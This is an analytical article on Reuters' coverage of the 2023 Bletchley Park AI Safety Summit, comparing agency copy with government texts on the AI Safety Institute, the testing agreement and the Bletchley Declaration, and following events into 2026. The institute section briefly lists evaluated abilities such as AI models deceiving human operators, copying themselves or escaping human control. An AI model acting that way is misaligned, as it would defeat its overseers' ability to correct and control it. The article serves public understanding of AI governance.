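# How Reuters Covered the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

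## Reuters and the months before the summit

The AI Safety Summit was an international meeting on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The British government hosted it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the estate in southern England where codebreakers worked during the Second World War. It invited about 100 guests from governments, technology companies, universities and non-profit groups. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had announced the summit in June, and Reuters covered it from then until the closing day. Because Reuters is a news agency, many people read its reports in other publications.

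### How agency copy travels

Reuters gathers, checks and writes up news for the newspapers, broadcasters and websites that subscribe to it, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. On its sales page, *Content Formats*, the agency has advertised more than 2,500 reporters and "ready-to-publish content", which clients can print as it arrives. Urgent news goes out in stages. Under the agency's instructions to its journalists, which a blog reposted as *The Drill for Breaking News* (2019), coverage normally begins with an alert, a headline-like line in capitals. A "newsbreak" marked urgent follows and puts the alert into context. A newsbreak on unexpected news should usually stay within two paragraphs or 100 words. If coverage starts without an alert, an "Update 1" must follow the newsbreak within 30 minutes. Fuller versions follow, each replacing the last. Around a big event, Reuters also publishes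 analyses of its significance and factboxes, lists of facts that it reissues with updates. In the 2008 edition of its Handbook of Journalism, Reuters ranked accuracy above speed and told staff not to bury a correction in a later version.

Reuters clients can retitle and shorten its stories. Editors short of space usually cut from the bottom, so the opening sentences are the most likely to reach readers, and they may reach a great many. In *The Agency Makes the (Online) News World go Round*, Boumans, Trilling and colleagues compared a year of Dutch agency copy with 247,161 print and online articles and traced up to 75% of the online articles to the agency. In *The Silent Partner*, Johnston and Forde looked at Australia's national agency and described a media culture that treats agency copy as "gospel", reusing it without checking and often without credit. If a Reuters story opens by describing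 a summit as a bid to arbitrate between great powers, some outlets will repeat that description without checking it.

Most of the Reuters reports on the summit survive as copies published by its clients, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. Wording that appears in two unconnected copies almost certainly came from Reuters, but a headline may not have. Omissions are even weaker evidence of what Reuters wrote. In VOA's copy of the factbox, *AI Safety to Be the Focus of UK Summit This Week* (2023), the name of the computer scientist Stuart Russell is missing from a sentence where a photograph interrupts it. When two copies differ, the client may have edited the text, or Reuters may have updated it in between.

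### The June announcement

The agency's first report went out on 7 or 8 June 2023, while Sunak was in Washington. It survives in at least two copies with nearly identical body text: Inquirer Technology's *Britain to host first global summit on artificial intelligence safety* (2023) and MalaysiaNow's *Britain to host first global summit on AI safety*, which adds a summary line under the headline. The opening sentence gives equal space to Britain's plan to host a summit later in the year and Sunak's planned discussion of the technology with President Joe Biden that Thursday. The claim that the summit would be the first of its kind appears in both headlines but in neither body text.

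Reuters took most of the substance from the UK government's press release of 7 June, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*. It repeated, almost word for word and with attribution, the release's statement that the summit would consider the risks of AI, "including frontier systems", and how countries could reduce them together. It added some context, such as Elon Musk's remark, after a trip to China, that the Chinese government also meant to regulate AI.

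Reuters did not explain "frontier". The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), later defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Under this definition, a model can stop counting as frontier AI when more advanced ones appear. The government picked out two dangers of frontier AI. One was misuse, for example to help with a biological or cyber attack, and the other was loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to keep in line with human values. It left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to domestic policy and to international bodies already working on them.

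Existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, is narrower than either danger. The June press release came close to it by citing a recent warning from dozens of experts that AI might endanger humanity much as pandemics or nuclear weapons could. It also included the argument that leaving the EU let Britain act faster. Neither point is in the two copies of the Reuters report. Since the copies agree, Reuters probably left both points out of that version, though a fuller one may have had them. By October, Brexit and danger to humanity had become the frame of the story.

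### Coulter's October preview

Reuters published Martin Coulter's preview, *Britain aims for global leadership role with AI safety summit*, in the month before the meeting, in the week the government published its agenda. Coulter argued in the first sentence that Britain wanted a role after Brexit as an arbiter between the United States, China and the European Union in an important technology.

He did not attribute that thesis to anyone, and it does not match what the government had said in June. In its press release, the government spoke of Britain standing with "likeminded allies" to lead the way, and said Brexit let the country act faster. Leading allies is different from standing between blocs, so "arbiter" was Reuters' interpretation of British policy, and the article's support for it is rather thin. That support comes mainly from Marc Warner, chief executive of the London AI firm Faculty.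 Warner argued, roughly, that the world has three big poles, that none would readily let another host an international effort, and that Britain is "relatively neutral" between them. This is a decent argument for Britain as a venue, but it does not show that the three would accept Britain as a judge. Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of the two chief organisers, disclaimed any such role. He told Reuters that the summit would make no laws or treaties, but would bring people with very different opinions into a conversation.

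Coulter's second claim was that the summit would "focus heavily on the existential threat" that some lawmakers, including Sunak, feared from AI. He contrasted this with the EU, which had so far prioritised human rights and corporate transparency. The contrast is fair, but the government's introduction to the summit does not use the word "existential", and of the two dangers it names, misuse and loss of control, only the second fits the term easily. In his next sentence, Coulter reported Sunak's warning that criminals and terrorists might use AI to make weapons of mass destruction. That is misuse, and a terrorist attack can be terrible without threatening the human species. A reader of the preview could easily have thought the summit was almost entirely about extinction.

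The main critic in the piece is Stephanie Hare, a researcher in technology ethics, who said that most people she spoke to were "baffled" by the British approach and asked what the government was going to do about the threat. Coulter introduced her by saying that some experts saw more pressing matters, but he did not list them. The government had in effect done so when it assigned misinformation, bias and automation to other forums, which was its answer to the objection. The article left out that answer too, so readers learned that there was a dispute but not much about what it involved.

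Brando Benifei made a more precise point, that the summit might be working with a different concept of safety from the one in the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, which centred on fundamental rights. Benifei was one of two members of the European Parliament who had led the drafting of the Act, and neither he nor his colleague Dragos Tudorache had an invitation when the article was written. A summit on frontier AI was the right meeting if safety meant keeping control of very capable models, but its agenda left out much of the subject if safety meant protecting people from unfair or intrusive systems already in use. Coulter also reported criticism of the invitation to China.

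Coulter disclosed that both named defenders had a stake in the summit, since Clifford was organising it and Warner was attending. Coulter did not mention that Warner had already endorsed it in the government's press release, where he called the UK "perfectly placed" to provide leadership and international collaboration. The same release said that OpenAI had appointed Faculty as a technical partner. These details would have helped readers weigh Warner's view of British neutrality, though they don't make him wrong.

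The rest of the case for Britain was commercial. Coulter cited figures from the data firm Dealroom showing that British technology companies raised more capital in 2022 than French and German ones combined, and a Google analysis estimating that further AI investment could add £400 billion to the British economy by 2030. He also wrote that OpenAI announced its first foreign office, in London, in the weeks after Sunak's announcement. According to the government's release of 7 June, OpenAI had opened a London office the month before, which conflicts with Coulter's account. These facts concern London as a place to do business and do little to support the thesis in the first sentence.

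### The eve of the summit

By the last day of October, some of Coulter's open questions had answers. The Reuters story from Bletchley Park, preserved on the Bahraini site GDN Online, opens with Britain convening governments, academics and companies to debate "how, and even if" anyone could contain the technology's risks. "Convene" fits Clifford's description of the event better than "arbiter" did. The second sentence keeps the thesis about Britain's place in the world, but in a softer form that no longer mentions Brexit. Sunak now wanted Britain to be an "intermediary" between the same three economic blocs.

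Sceptics appear again too. In October they had mostly asked whether Britain was worrying about the right dangers, but now they doubted how much influence it could have while the United States, the EU and the Group of Seven (G7) were pushing their own initiatives, some of them well advanced. Biden had signed an executive order on AI that Monday, which gave the doubt some force. Hare and Benifei do not appear, nor does the argument about fundamental rights. The EU's attendance had been uncertain when Coulter wrote, but Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, was now coming. François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, told Reuters that the danger lay in doing too little rather than too much, which is close to the British government's position.

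This time Reuters briefly explained frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models. The word "existential" is absent from the GDN Online copy. The idea appears only in the last sentence, which a client cutting from the bottom would have removed first. There, the agenda includes terrorists building bioweapons and the technology's potential to "outsmart humans and wreak havoc on the world". Reuters had not necessarily dropped the theme, since the GDN Online copy may have been cut, and both VOA and BusinessLIVE (2023) printed the statement in the same week's factbox that "so-called existential risks" dominated much of the agenda.

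### Existential risk in news about AI

Researchers have measured how often news about AI in general mentions existential risk. They did not measure coverage of the Bletchley summit, and Reuters is not among the outlets they name. As background, though, their figures make the October preview's emphasis look unusual.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) has the largest sample. The researchers collected English-language articles on AI from January 2022 to October 2024 and used the language model GPT-4o to pick out those that described harm and summarise each harm in a sentence. This left 16,312 articles from 157 outlets in 27 countries. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest. Existential risk, defined as possible extinction or the collapse of civilisation, came up in 7.24% of the articles. Societal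 risks such as job losses and political manipulation came up in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%. The existential share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, and lowest in Africa. In North America it was 6.7%.

These percentages are shares of the articles that report a harm, so the shares of all AI news must be smaller. The model also slightly overcounted existential risk. Judging by its published error rates, it applied the label to about 48 of the 1,060 test summaries, while the human coders applied it to 38. The printed instructions to the model describe the existential category with a sentence about unequal access to AI, apparently pasted from another entry, but the model still caught 95% of the true cases. Britain supplied 4,846 of the roughly 7,100 European articles that the researchers retrieved before filtering for harms, so the European figure of 9.0%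 is more relevant to a British summit than it first appears. Allaham and colleagues did not publish their list of outlets, so readers cannot tell from the paper whether Reuters is on it. Even if it is not, Reuters copy could have entered the sample under its clients' names.

The same team's follow-up, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers 12,385 articles from 105 outlets in six countries over the same period. It cannot settle the question because its seven risk categories do not include a separate one for existential risk. The nearest category, failures and limitations of AI systems, accounts for 18.9% of British articles and 20.1% of American ones, but it combines models that escape human control with models that are merely unreliable. The leading category in Britain was malicious use, at 38.0%, and misuse was also half of the summit's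 official focus. The researchers name only the outlets that supplied most of the articles, and Reuters is not among them.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared 5,846 articles published by 18 heavily visited news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It used software to label the kind of situation described in each sentence about AI. The share of articles with language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two people then read 400 of the danger-related sentences. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones; the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase concerned fraud and other specific abuses, but vague or very broad threats also roughly doubled. Reuters is not one of the 18 sites, though one of them, MSN, republishes other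 organisations' news. The sample ends on 31 May 2023, a week before Sunak announced the summit, so it describes the news coverage leading up to his announcement.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied three newspapers, in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, from June 2020 to September 2023. They found that all three compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change and tended to present the technology as inevitable but its outcome as open. The University of Manchester's summary of their work, *Less hype, more drama*, gives no percentages. A writer on a University of Nottingham blog counted about 200 British newspaper pieces on AI and existential risk between 2007 and 2023. The last was a Times report that used the word "existential" in a headline about Sunak's summit, so Reuters was not alone in linking the event to existential risk.

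The Reuters Institute is a research centre at Oxford, not part of the newsroom. Its *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a 2018 study in which industry supplied 33% of the distinct sources in British AI coverage, almost twice as many as universities. Coulter quoted six people in his preview. Warner was the only company executive, Clifford was an investor working for the government, and Hare was the only independent researcher.

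## The 26 October speech, the AI Safety Institute and the testing agreement

On 26 October 2023, six days before the summit, Sunak gave a speech about AI at the Royal Society in London. He announced the AI Safety Institute, a state body to test advanced models. On 2 November, the summit's last day, he announced that governments and AI companies would test new models together before release, with the institute doing Britain's part. Reuters issued more than one version of each story. Its two reports of the speech have different leads, although the longer one repeats most of the shorter one further down. Its versions of the testing story are much more alike, but one small change affects how much the summit seems to have achieved.

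### Two reports of one speech

The first report, by James and Schomberg, has two paragraphs and fewer than 100 words, the length Reuters prescribes for a newsbreak. It opens with Sunak's announcement of "the world's first" AI safety institute. The second paragraph is a quotation saying the institute's work would cover everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. The report does not mention weapons or loss of human control.

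The fuller story, *UK's Sunak says only governments can tackle AI risks* (Sandle, 2023), opened instead with Sunak's claim that only governments could tackle the risks of AI. The same sentence listed three of those risks: AI could make chemical or biological weapons easier to build, spread fear and, in a "worse-case scenario", escape human control. The institute moved down to the third paragraph and was no longer described as the world's first. This was a reasonable news judgement, since the warnings were more striking than a new research body, but the new opening fits the speech less closely than the old one.

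In the official transcript, *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), Sunak said that only governments "can properly assess the risks to national security", a claim limited to assessment and to one class of risk. He also said that only nation states have the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe. This second claim is closer to Sandle's paraphrase, but Sunak went on to say that Britain could not do this alone and that its efforts depended on working with the AI companies. His immediate point was that companies should not be the only ones testing their own products, or "marking their own homework". Sandle's story does not include that argument.

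Sunak said in the speech that terrorist groups might use AI to spread fear, but Sandle's first sentence reads as though the technology would spread it on its own. The story also omits Sunak's warning that criminals could exploit AI for cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse, so its list of dangers leans towards the remote and spectacular.

Sunak placed loss of control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases". The opening of the Reuters story presented it as a worst case, which conveys that it is extreme but not that it is unlikely. The full phrase appears in a quotation in the fifth paragraph, so an outlet that printed only the first four would have omitted it.

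Sandle left out Sunak's other reassurances. Sunak had said that people did not need to lose sleep over this risk now, that he did not want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen. But Sandle also left out the most frightening passage of the speech, in which Sunak quoted a statement by hundreds of AI experts that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The story covers existential risk only briefly, and it would be unfair to accuse Reuters of picking out the alarming parts.

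The omission of regulation matters more. Sunak said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", called this a point of principle, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He offered the institute as an alternative, at least for the time being, so that the state could learn to test the models before it legislated. Without this part of the speech, a story that opens with the claim that only governments can tackle the risks of AI reads as if new laws were coming, which is close to the opposite of what he proposed.

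The case for AI's benefits is missing too, although it takes up much of the speech. Sunak described a project at Moorfields Eye Hospital to predict heart attacks, strokes and Parkinson's disease from a picture of the eye, and he hoped for nuclear fusion, cheaper food and cancer vaccines. He also gave spending figures:

- £100 million, already invested, for a taskforce on AI safety, which he called more than any other country had spent
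- a further £100 million for the use of AI against previously incurable diseases
- almost £1 billion for a supercomputer
- £2.5 billion for quantum computers

By these figures, the government was putting about 35 times as much into computing as into the taskforce. Reuters reported none of these figures. The surviving copy of Sandle's story, from the American site Lincoln Daily News, ends with the credits for the reporter and three editors, so the site probably did not cut the end of the story. Reuters may have issued a longer version elsewhere.

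Sandle also reported Sunak saying that he could not guarantee China's attendance. This is not in the transcript, and was presumably an answer to a question after the speech. Reuters was by now treating Coulter's thesis about Britain's role after Brexit as background, and Sandle repeated it, again without attribution, although Sunak did not mention Brexit in the speech.

### What the institute was for

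Neither report mentioned that the institute grew out of an existing body. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* says it was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce. Sunak said this taskforce had received £100 million. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, published on 2 November, described the change as putting the taskforce "on a permanent footing".

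The United States announced an AI safety institute on 1 November, the day before the British one formally launched. The US institute would sit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Sunak had announced his institute less than a week earlier and already had a team at work, so the claim that it was the "world's first" holds up. In the government's press release on the testing agreement, Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, promised that the two institutes would work "in lockstep". Reuters carried a remark that the Americans had upstaged Sunak.

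The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper, gives the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its staff would evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research and share information with other governments, companies and the public. An evaluation here means a thorough assessment of the properties of a system that bear on safety. The early ones would cover four areas:

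- whether a model gives real help to someone planning harm, for example with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon
- effects on society, such as manipulation, biased output and damage to democracy
- how well a system's safeguards stand up to attack
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or copying itself without help

The government's paper also makes a more careful version of Sunak's claim, arguing that only governments can run evaluations on national security because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. This is fairly persuasive for weapons, because a tester can't judge whether a model's advice would help to make one without knowing what good advice looks like, and states have reasons to keep that secret. The argument is less persuasive for bias or manipulation, which academics can study without secret knowledge.

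The institute would not be a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe" and would have no responsibility for release decisions. A company could therefore release a model even after the institute had found serious problems with it. The government also warned that evaluations might miss the full extent of a model's abilities. Reuters could not have taken these details from the paper on 26 October, because the government did not publish it until November, but they matter for the story Reuters wrote on 2 November.

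### From "potentially landmark" to "landmark"

The first Reuters report of the testing agreement, by Sandle, Coulter and colleagues, is careful. It opens by attributing the news to Sunak, who said like-minded governments and AI companies had agreed on testing new models before release. It quotes his phrase "landmark agreement" and the official summary on assessing risks before and after deployment. It also notes that China was not on the list of participants.

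Rappler and NDTV printed the subsequent full story as *At UK's AI Summit Developers, Governments Agree On Testing To Manage Risks* (2023). Its opening sentence reports that leading AI developers "agreed to work with governments" on testing new frontier models before release, and describes this as "a potentially landmark achievement". It no longer attributes either the agreement or that judgement to Sunak. Rappler did not credit Reuters and NDTV credited only a syndicated feed, but much of the text matches a later version that carries Reuters' name.

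That later version appears in the Oman Observer and the Inquirer, both under the headline *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing*. It is clearly the later one because it describes Sunak's conversation with Musk as over, while the other version describes it as still to come. Its opening reads "in a 'landmark achievement' concluding the UK's artificial intelligence summit", which drops the word "potentially" and adds quotation marks around "landmark achievement".

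The sentence quotes the praise without identifying the speaker. In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) spoke of a "landmark agreement" and, separately, of "the achievements of this summit". The government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, quotes him calling it a "historic agreement". The phrase "landmark achievement" does not appear in either text or in the official statement of the agreement. Sunak may have used it at the press conference, but it is more likely that an editor combined Reuters' own earlier phrase with Sunak's, since the same version quotes "landmark agreement" correctly a few paragraphs down. Either way, the change removed "potentially", a useful hedge that showed readers the agreement's value depended on what happened next.

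### What the companies agreed to

The agreement is a chair's statement, which is the host's summary of what participants said. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the governments present as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and Britain, together with the EU. The companies listed are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Reuters named six of the ten and wrote that they "attended sessions", which is accurate and suitably cautious.

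The statement uses weaker verbs than "agreed". Participants "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together to work on testing. They "acknowledged" that the risks of new models should be rigorously assessed before and after deployment. Governments "plan" to invest in their own testing capacity, depending on their circumstances. No company committed to handing over a particular model or to waiting for a result before releasing it. The statement sets no terms of access, such as how long testers would have or whether they would see a version without its safeguards, and no penalty for refusing.

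The first sentence of the Reuters story is defensible as a summary of intentions, but it makes a general principle sound like a commitment to act. In a later paragraph of both full versions, Reuters accurately reported that governments and companies had agreed "on the principle that models should be rigorously assessed". It also quoted von der Leyen's warning that complex algorithms could never be exhaustively tested, but did not tell readers that the companies' participation in testing was voluntary.

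In his closing speech, Sunak welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". This is the closest thing in the record to a promise of access, and it comes from the UK, the recipient, rather than from the companies. The surviving Reuters copies do not include the statement.

Two specialist outlets covered the same event differently. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* kept the attribution to Sunak in its headline, reported the "privileged access", and said it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding, a question Reuters should also have raised. *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, was less restrained than Reuters. It called the participating countries "signatories", said officials "will" examine models to make sure that their use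 does no harm, and left xAI off its list of companies.

Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said in the British government's own press release that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". UKTN reported that the Labour Party, then in opposition, had promised the same day to require independent testing before release.

The statement gives governments a growing role in seeing that external evaluations take place for models "developed within their countries", working with other governments "as appropriate". Most of the companies taking part were American. On this wording, the US government had the main responsibility for testing their models, and the British institute's early access depended on the goodwill of the companies and, as it later turned out, of the White House.

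### Access since the summit

Sunak said at Bletchley Park that the AI Safety Institute would be ready to assess the next generation of models before their release in 2024. The institute announced in its third progress report, early that year, that it had begun testing advanced systems for harmful capabilities before deployment. The announcement is good evidence that some developers had given the institute access to their models, but not that all ten companies had. The institute had 23 technical researchers at the time and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year.

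The government renamed the body the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute's official page now describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which is plainer than the earlier aim of minimising surprise but not very different. That page lists the institute under the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, but the institute's own website still lists it under the science department.

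Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judged the institute highly effective. They credited its pre-release evaluations with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, and noted that other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, its free testing software. But they pointed out that the institute still has no legal power to make companies share models, and that only legislation could change this. Labour has not fulfilled its promise of compulsory testing in the more than two years since it won the 2024 election.

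The weakness of the voluntary arrangement became obvious in September 2026, when Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the British testers, which implies that it had cooperated until then. About two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as Anthropic's second failure in a month to submit a model.

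Reuters relayed the Politico report on 25 September. According to the copy titled *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, as The Straits Times recounted in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days and concluded that the institute could no longer take its access for granted.

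The White House request arguably fits the 2023 statement, under which each government handles the testing of models developed in its own country and involves others as it sees fit. The request is much harder to reconcile with Reuters' opening sentence, which suggested that developers had agreed to let governments test new models before release. Anyone who relied on that sentence would have expected the 2026 news to be mainly about a broken agreement, but there had been no firm commitment.

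The institute can test some models without a company's permission. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, though testers usually have to wait for its release. In its recent comparison of hacking abilities, the AI Security Institute found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays this small, testing a closed model before release gives the government perhaps half a year's warning before anyone can download a model with similar abilities. Early access is therefore valuable, but an agreement with a few companies covers only part of the problem.

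The institute's latest intervention was about the risk Sunak had called the most unlikely. On 30 November 2026 the current prime minister, Andy Burnham, read a parliamentary committee part of a letter from the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far the process will go and whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement, according to the transcript posted by a committee member, Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

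Reuters covered this speech much as it had covered Sunak's. The version printed by The Straits Times as *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) opens with Burnham's warning that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The directors' qualification that they "remain highly uncertain" appears three paragraphs later. Reuters also quoted their judgement that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The story included the prime minister's remark that he did not wish to be alarmist, whereas Sandle's report had left out the same remark by Sunak in 2023.

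## The Bletchley Declaration and China's part in it

On 1 November, the summit's first day, the British government published the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on the risks of AI. Gale and Xing (2023) wrote in the China Daily report *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* that governments had agreed a statement on those risks before the summit opened. Reporters therefore had a finished text to work from, and much of the news was who had agreed to it. Reuters issued at least three versions of its story that day. The first two focused on Britain publishing a declaration, and the third focused on China agreeing to cooperate.

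### From 28 to "more than 25"

The first report, by James and Suleiman, has three sentences. It opens with Britain publishing a declaration "agreed with countries including the United States and China", and gives the total as 28 countries, but the declaration lists 28 countries and the EU. The error probably came from the UK government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), which counts the EU among the 28 in its first line but later refers to 28 countries "as well as the EU".

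Reuters' *Britain publishes ‘Bletchley Declaration’ on AI safety*, a fuller version preserved in Stabroek News, has the correct count. The Stabroek copy has no correction notice, but the newspaper may have removed one.

This version also quotes Sunak calling the declaration a "landmark achievement". A day later, Reuters put the same phrase in quotation marks at the top of its story on the testing agreement. An editor may have moved Sunak's praise from one agreement to the other, which is a simpler explanation than Reuters blending his words with its own.

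Reuters had published its main story by early evening. It opens with China, which "agreed to work with the United States, European Union and other countries" to manage AI risk collectively. Leading with China was sensible, because the United States and the EU already discussed AI in the G7, and Matt Clifford later told MPs that the declaration was the first such statement to include both the US and China (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). But the sentence suggests that China had joined other countries' project, when every government had accepted the same text. The word "collectively" comes from the British press release and is not in the declaration. The South China Morning Post ran the story under two headlines, *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023), which keeps Reuters' order, and *US, China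 and EU agree to work together on AI risks* (2023), which puts the US first.

In its main story, Reuters changed the count to "more than 25 countries" and the EU. That phrase, which Sunak had used in the press release, is accurate but vaguer than the figure Reuters already had. Gale and Xing counted 27 countries and the EU, while Henshall (2023) counted 29 countries in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, an article for TIME. Henshall's figure is defensible, since "countries" includes international organisations such as the EU, according to a note under the declaration.

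Clifford told MPs that all 28 countries attending had signed, but this may not be quite right. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks*, dated 2 November 2023, lists the same participants plus Mexico. Either Mexico attended without joining the declaration or one of the lists is wrong. New Zealand joined it in October 2024.

### What the governments agreed

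The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) sets out a two-part agenda on frontier AI:

- identifying risks of shared concern and building a scientific understanding of them
- building "respective risk-based policies", with cooperation where appropriate, while recognising that national approaches may differ

Reuters reported the first part accurately. It paraphrased the second as "cross-country policies", leaving out the word "respective". The governments had agreed that each would make its own policies, but Reuters's wording would have led readers to expect shared ones.

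The main story went further, reporting that countries needed to "establish a common approach on oversight". The declaration contains no such commitment. "Oversight" appears in it once, in a list of matters that need attention, where it means human supervision of AI. The closest it comes to a common approach is a sentence noting that cooperation on shared principles and codes of conduct could be relevant, "where appropriate". The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that many participants thought compatible rules did not require "complete uniformity of domestic approaches". By the next day Reuters had changed its wording to a common approach to "identifying risks and ways to mitigate them", which is fair for identifying risks but still too strong for mitigating them.

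Reuters's use of "signed" is a smaller problem. The published text has no signatures, only a list of "countries represented", which "agreed to" the declaration according to the chair's summary. But Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, used "signed" in the press release, and her department repeated it in a written statement, the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Reuters was following its sources, and the word is harmless in everyday speech. In the main story, however, it appears in the same sentence as the common approach on oversight, and the combination makes the declaration sound like a treaty. None of the surviving Reuters reports from that day mentions that the declaration was non-binding.

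The declaration mostly uses the verbs "affirm", "recognise", "resolve" and "encourage". Its firmest commitments are to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. It creates no regulator, penalty or deadline for passing a law. The governments said developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about how they would measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. Reuters' second version reported that encouragement correctly.

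In the declaration's most striking sentence, the governments saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. The British press release quoted this sentence, but none of the surviving Reuters reports does, and this was the biggest omission in the day's coverage. The main story instead attributed the fear of an "existential threat" to some technology executives and political leaders. It then quoted Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who did not think current models posed any "significant catastrophic harms". His statement doesn't conflict with the declaration, because the governments were talking about what such models might become able to do. But readers could have concluded that only certain individuals worried about catastrophe, when China, the United States and 26 other countries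 had accepted the possibility in writing that day.

The declaration stops short of existential risk. It does not mention extinction, and it refers to loss of control only as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also covers more than the "so-called existential risks" that the main story described as the summit's subject. The governments called human rights, fairness, bias and privacy "critically important" too. Clifford told the MPs that he regarded unacceptable bias in an AI system as a safety risk, which partly answers Benifei's doubt in October about whose idea of safety the summit would use.

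### Getting China to Bletchley

On 19 September, James and Young reported in two sentences that Britain had invited China. A longer Reuters report, preserved by VOA as *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*, included the argument of James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, that Britain could not protect its public from AI if it excluded one of the leading nations in the technology. It also gave the main reason for unease, which was the arrest in March of a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. The Chinese embassy could not immediately say whether China would attend.

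On 26 October, James and M reported that Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had told the BBC that China had accepted its invitation, "but we will wait to see everyone who actually turns up". Sunak said the same day that he could not guarantee China's attendance. The two statements are consistent, and Reuters was right not to treat China's acceptance as confirmation that it would attend.

The best original reporting in this part of the coverage is Chen and Goh's 30 October story. Two unnamed sources told them that China would send Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, which it did. One source added that Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences would be represented. The other said that Britain had first invited President Xi Jinping, and that there had been a big discussion over whether to invite any Chinese officials at all. If Britain did invite Xi, China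 sent someone far more junior than Britain had asked for. The main story of 1 November did not mention this.

The US ambassador in London told Reuters of China's invitation, "This is the UK invitation, this is not the U.S." The quote appears in Aaj TV (2023), the longest copy of the main story. Both that copy and a shorter one in The Daily Herald, *China, US and EU agree to work together on AI safety*, reported that some British lawmakers questioned China's presence because trust was so low.

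### What Wu said

Wu told the opening session that China was ready to help build an international "governance framework" for AI and that all countries, large or small, had "equal rights to develop and use AI". The main story printed the second remark without comment. Two days later, *AI summit a start but global agreement a distant hope* (Coulter and Sandle, 2023) introduced that remark as a sign of tension between China and the West, but did not explain what the tension was about.

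In Henshall's article, Bill Drexel, a researcher at an American defence think tank, took Wu's remark about equal rights as an allusion to US export controls on advanced chips, which Washington had tightened on 17 October. Another reading is that Wu was speaking for poorer countries. *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, has the delegation asking for developing countries to be better represented in the governance of AI. Wu could easily have meant both, but Reuters readers would have needed at least the first explanation to understand why the remark signalled tension.

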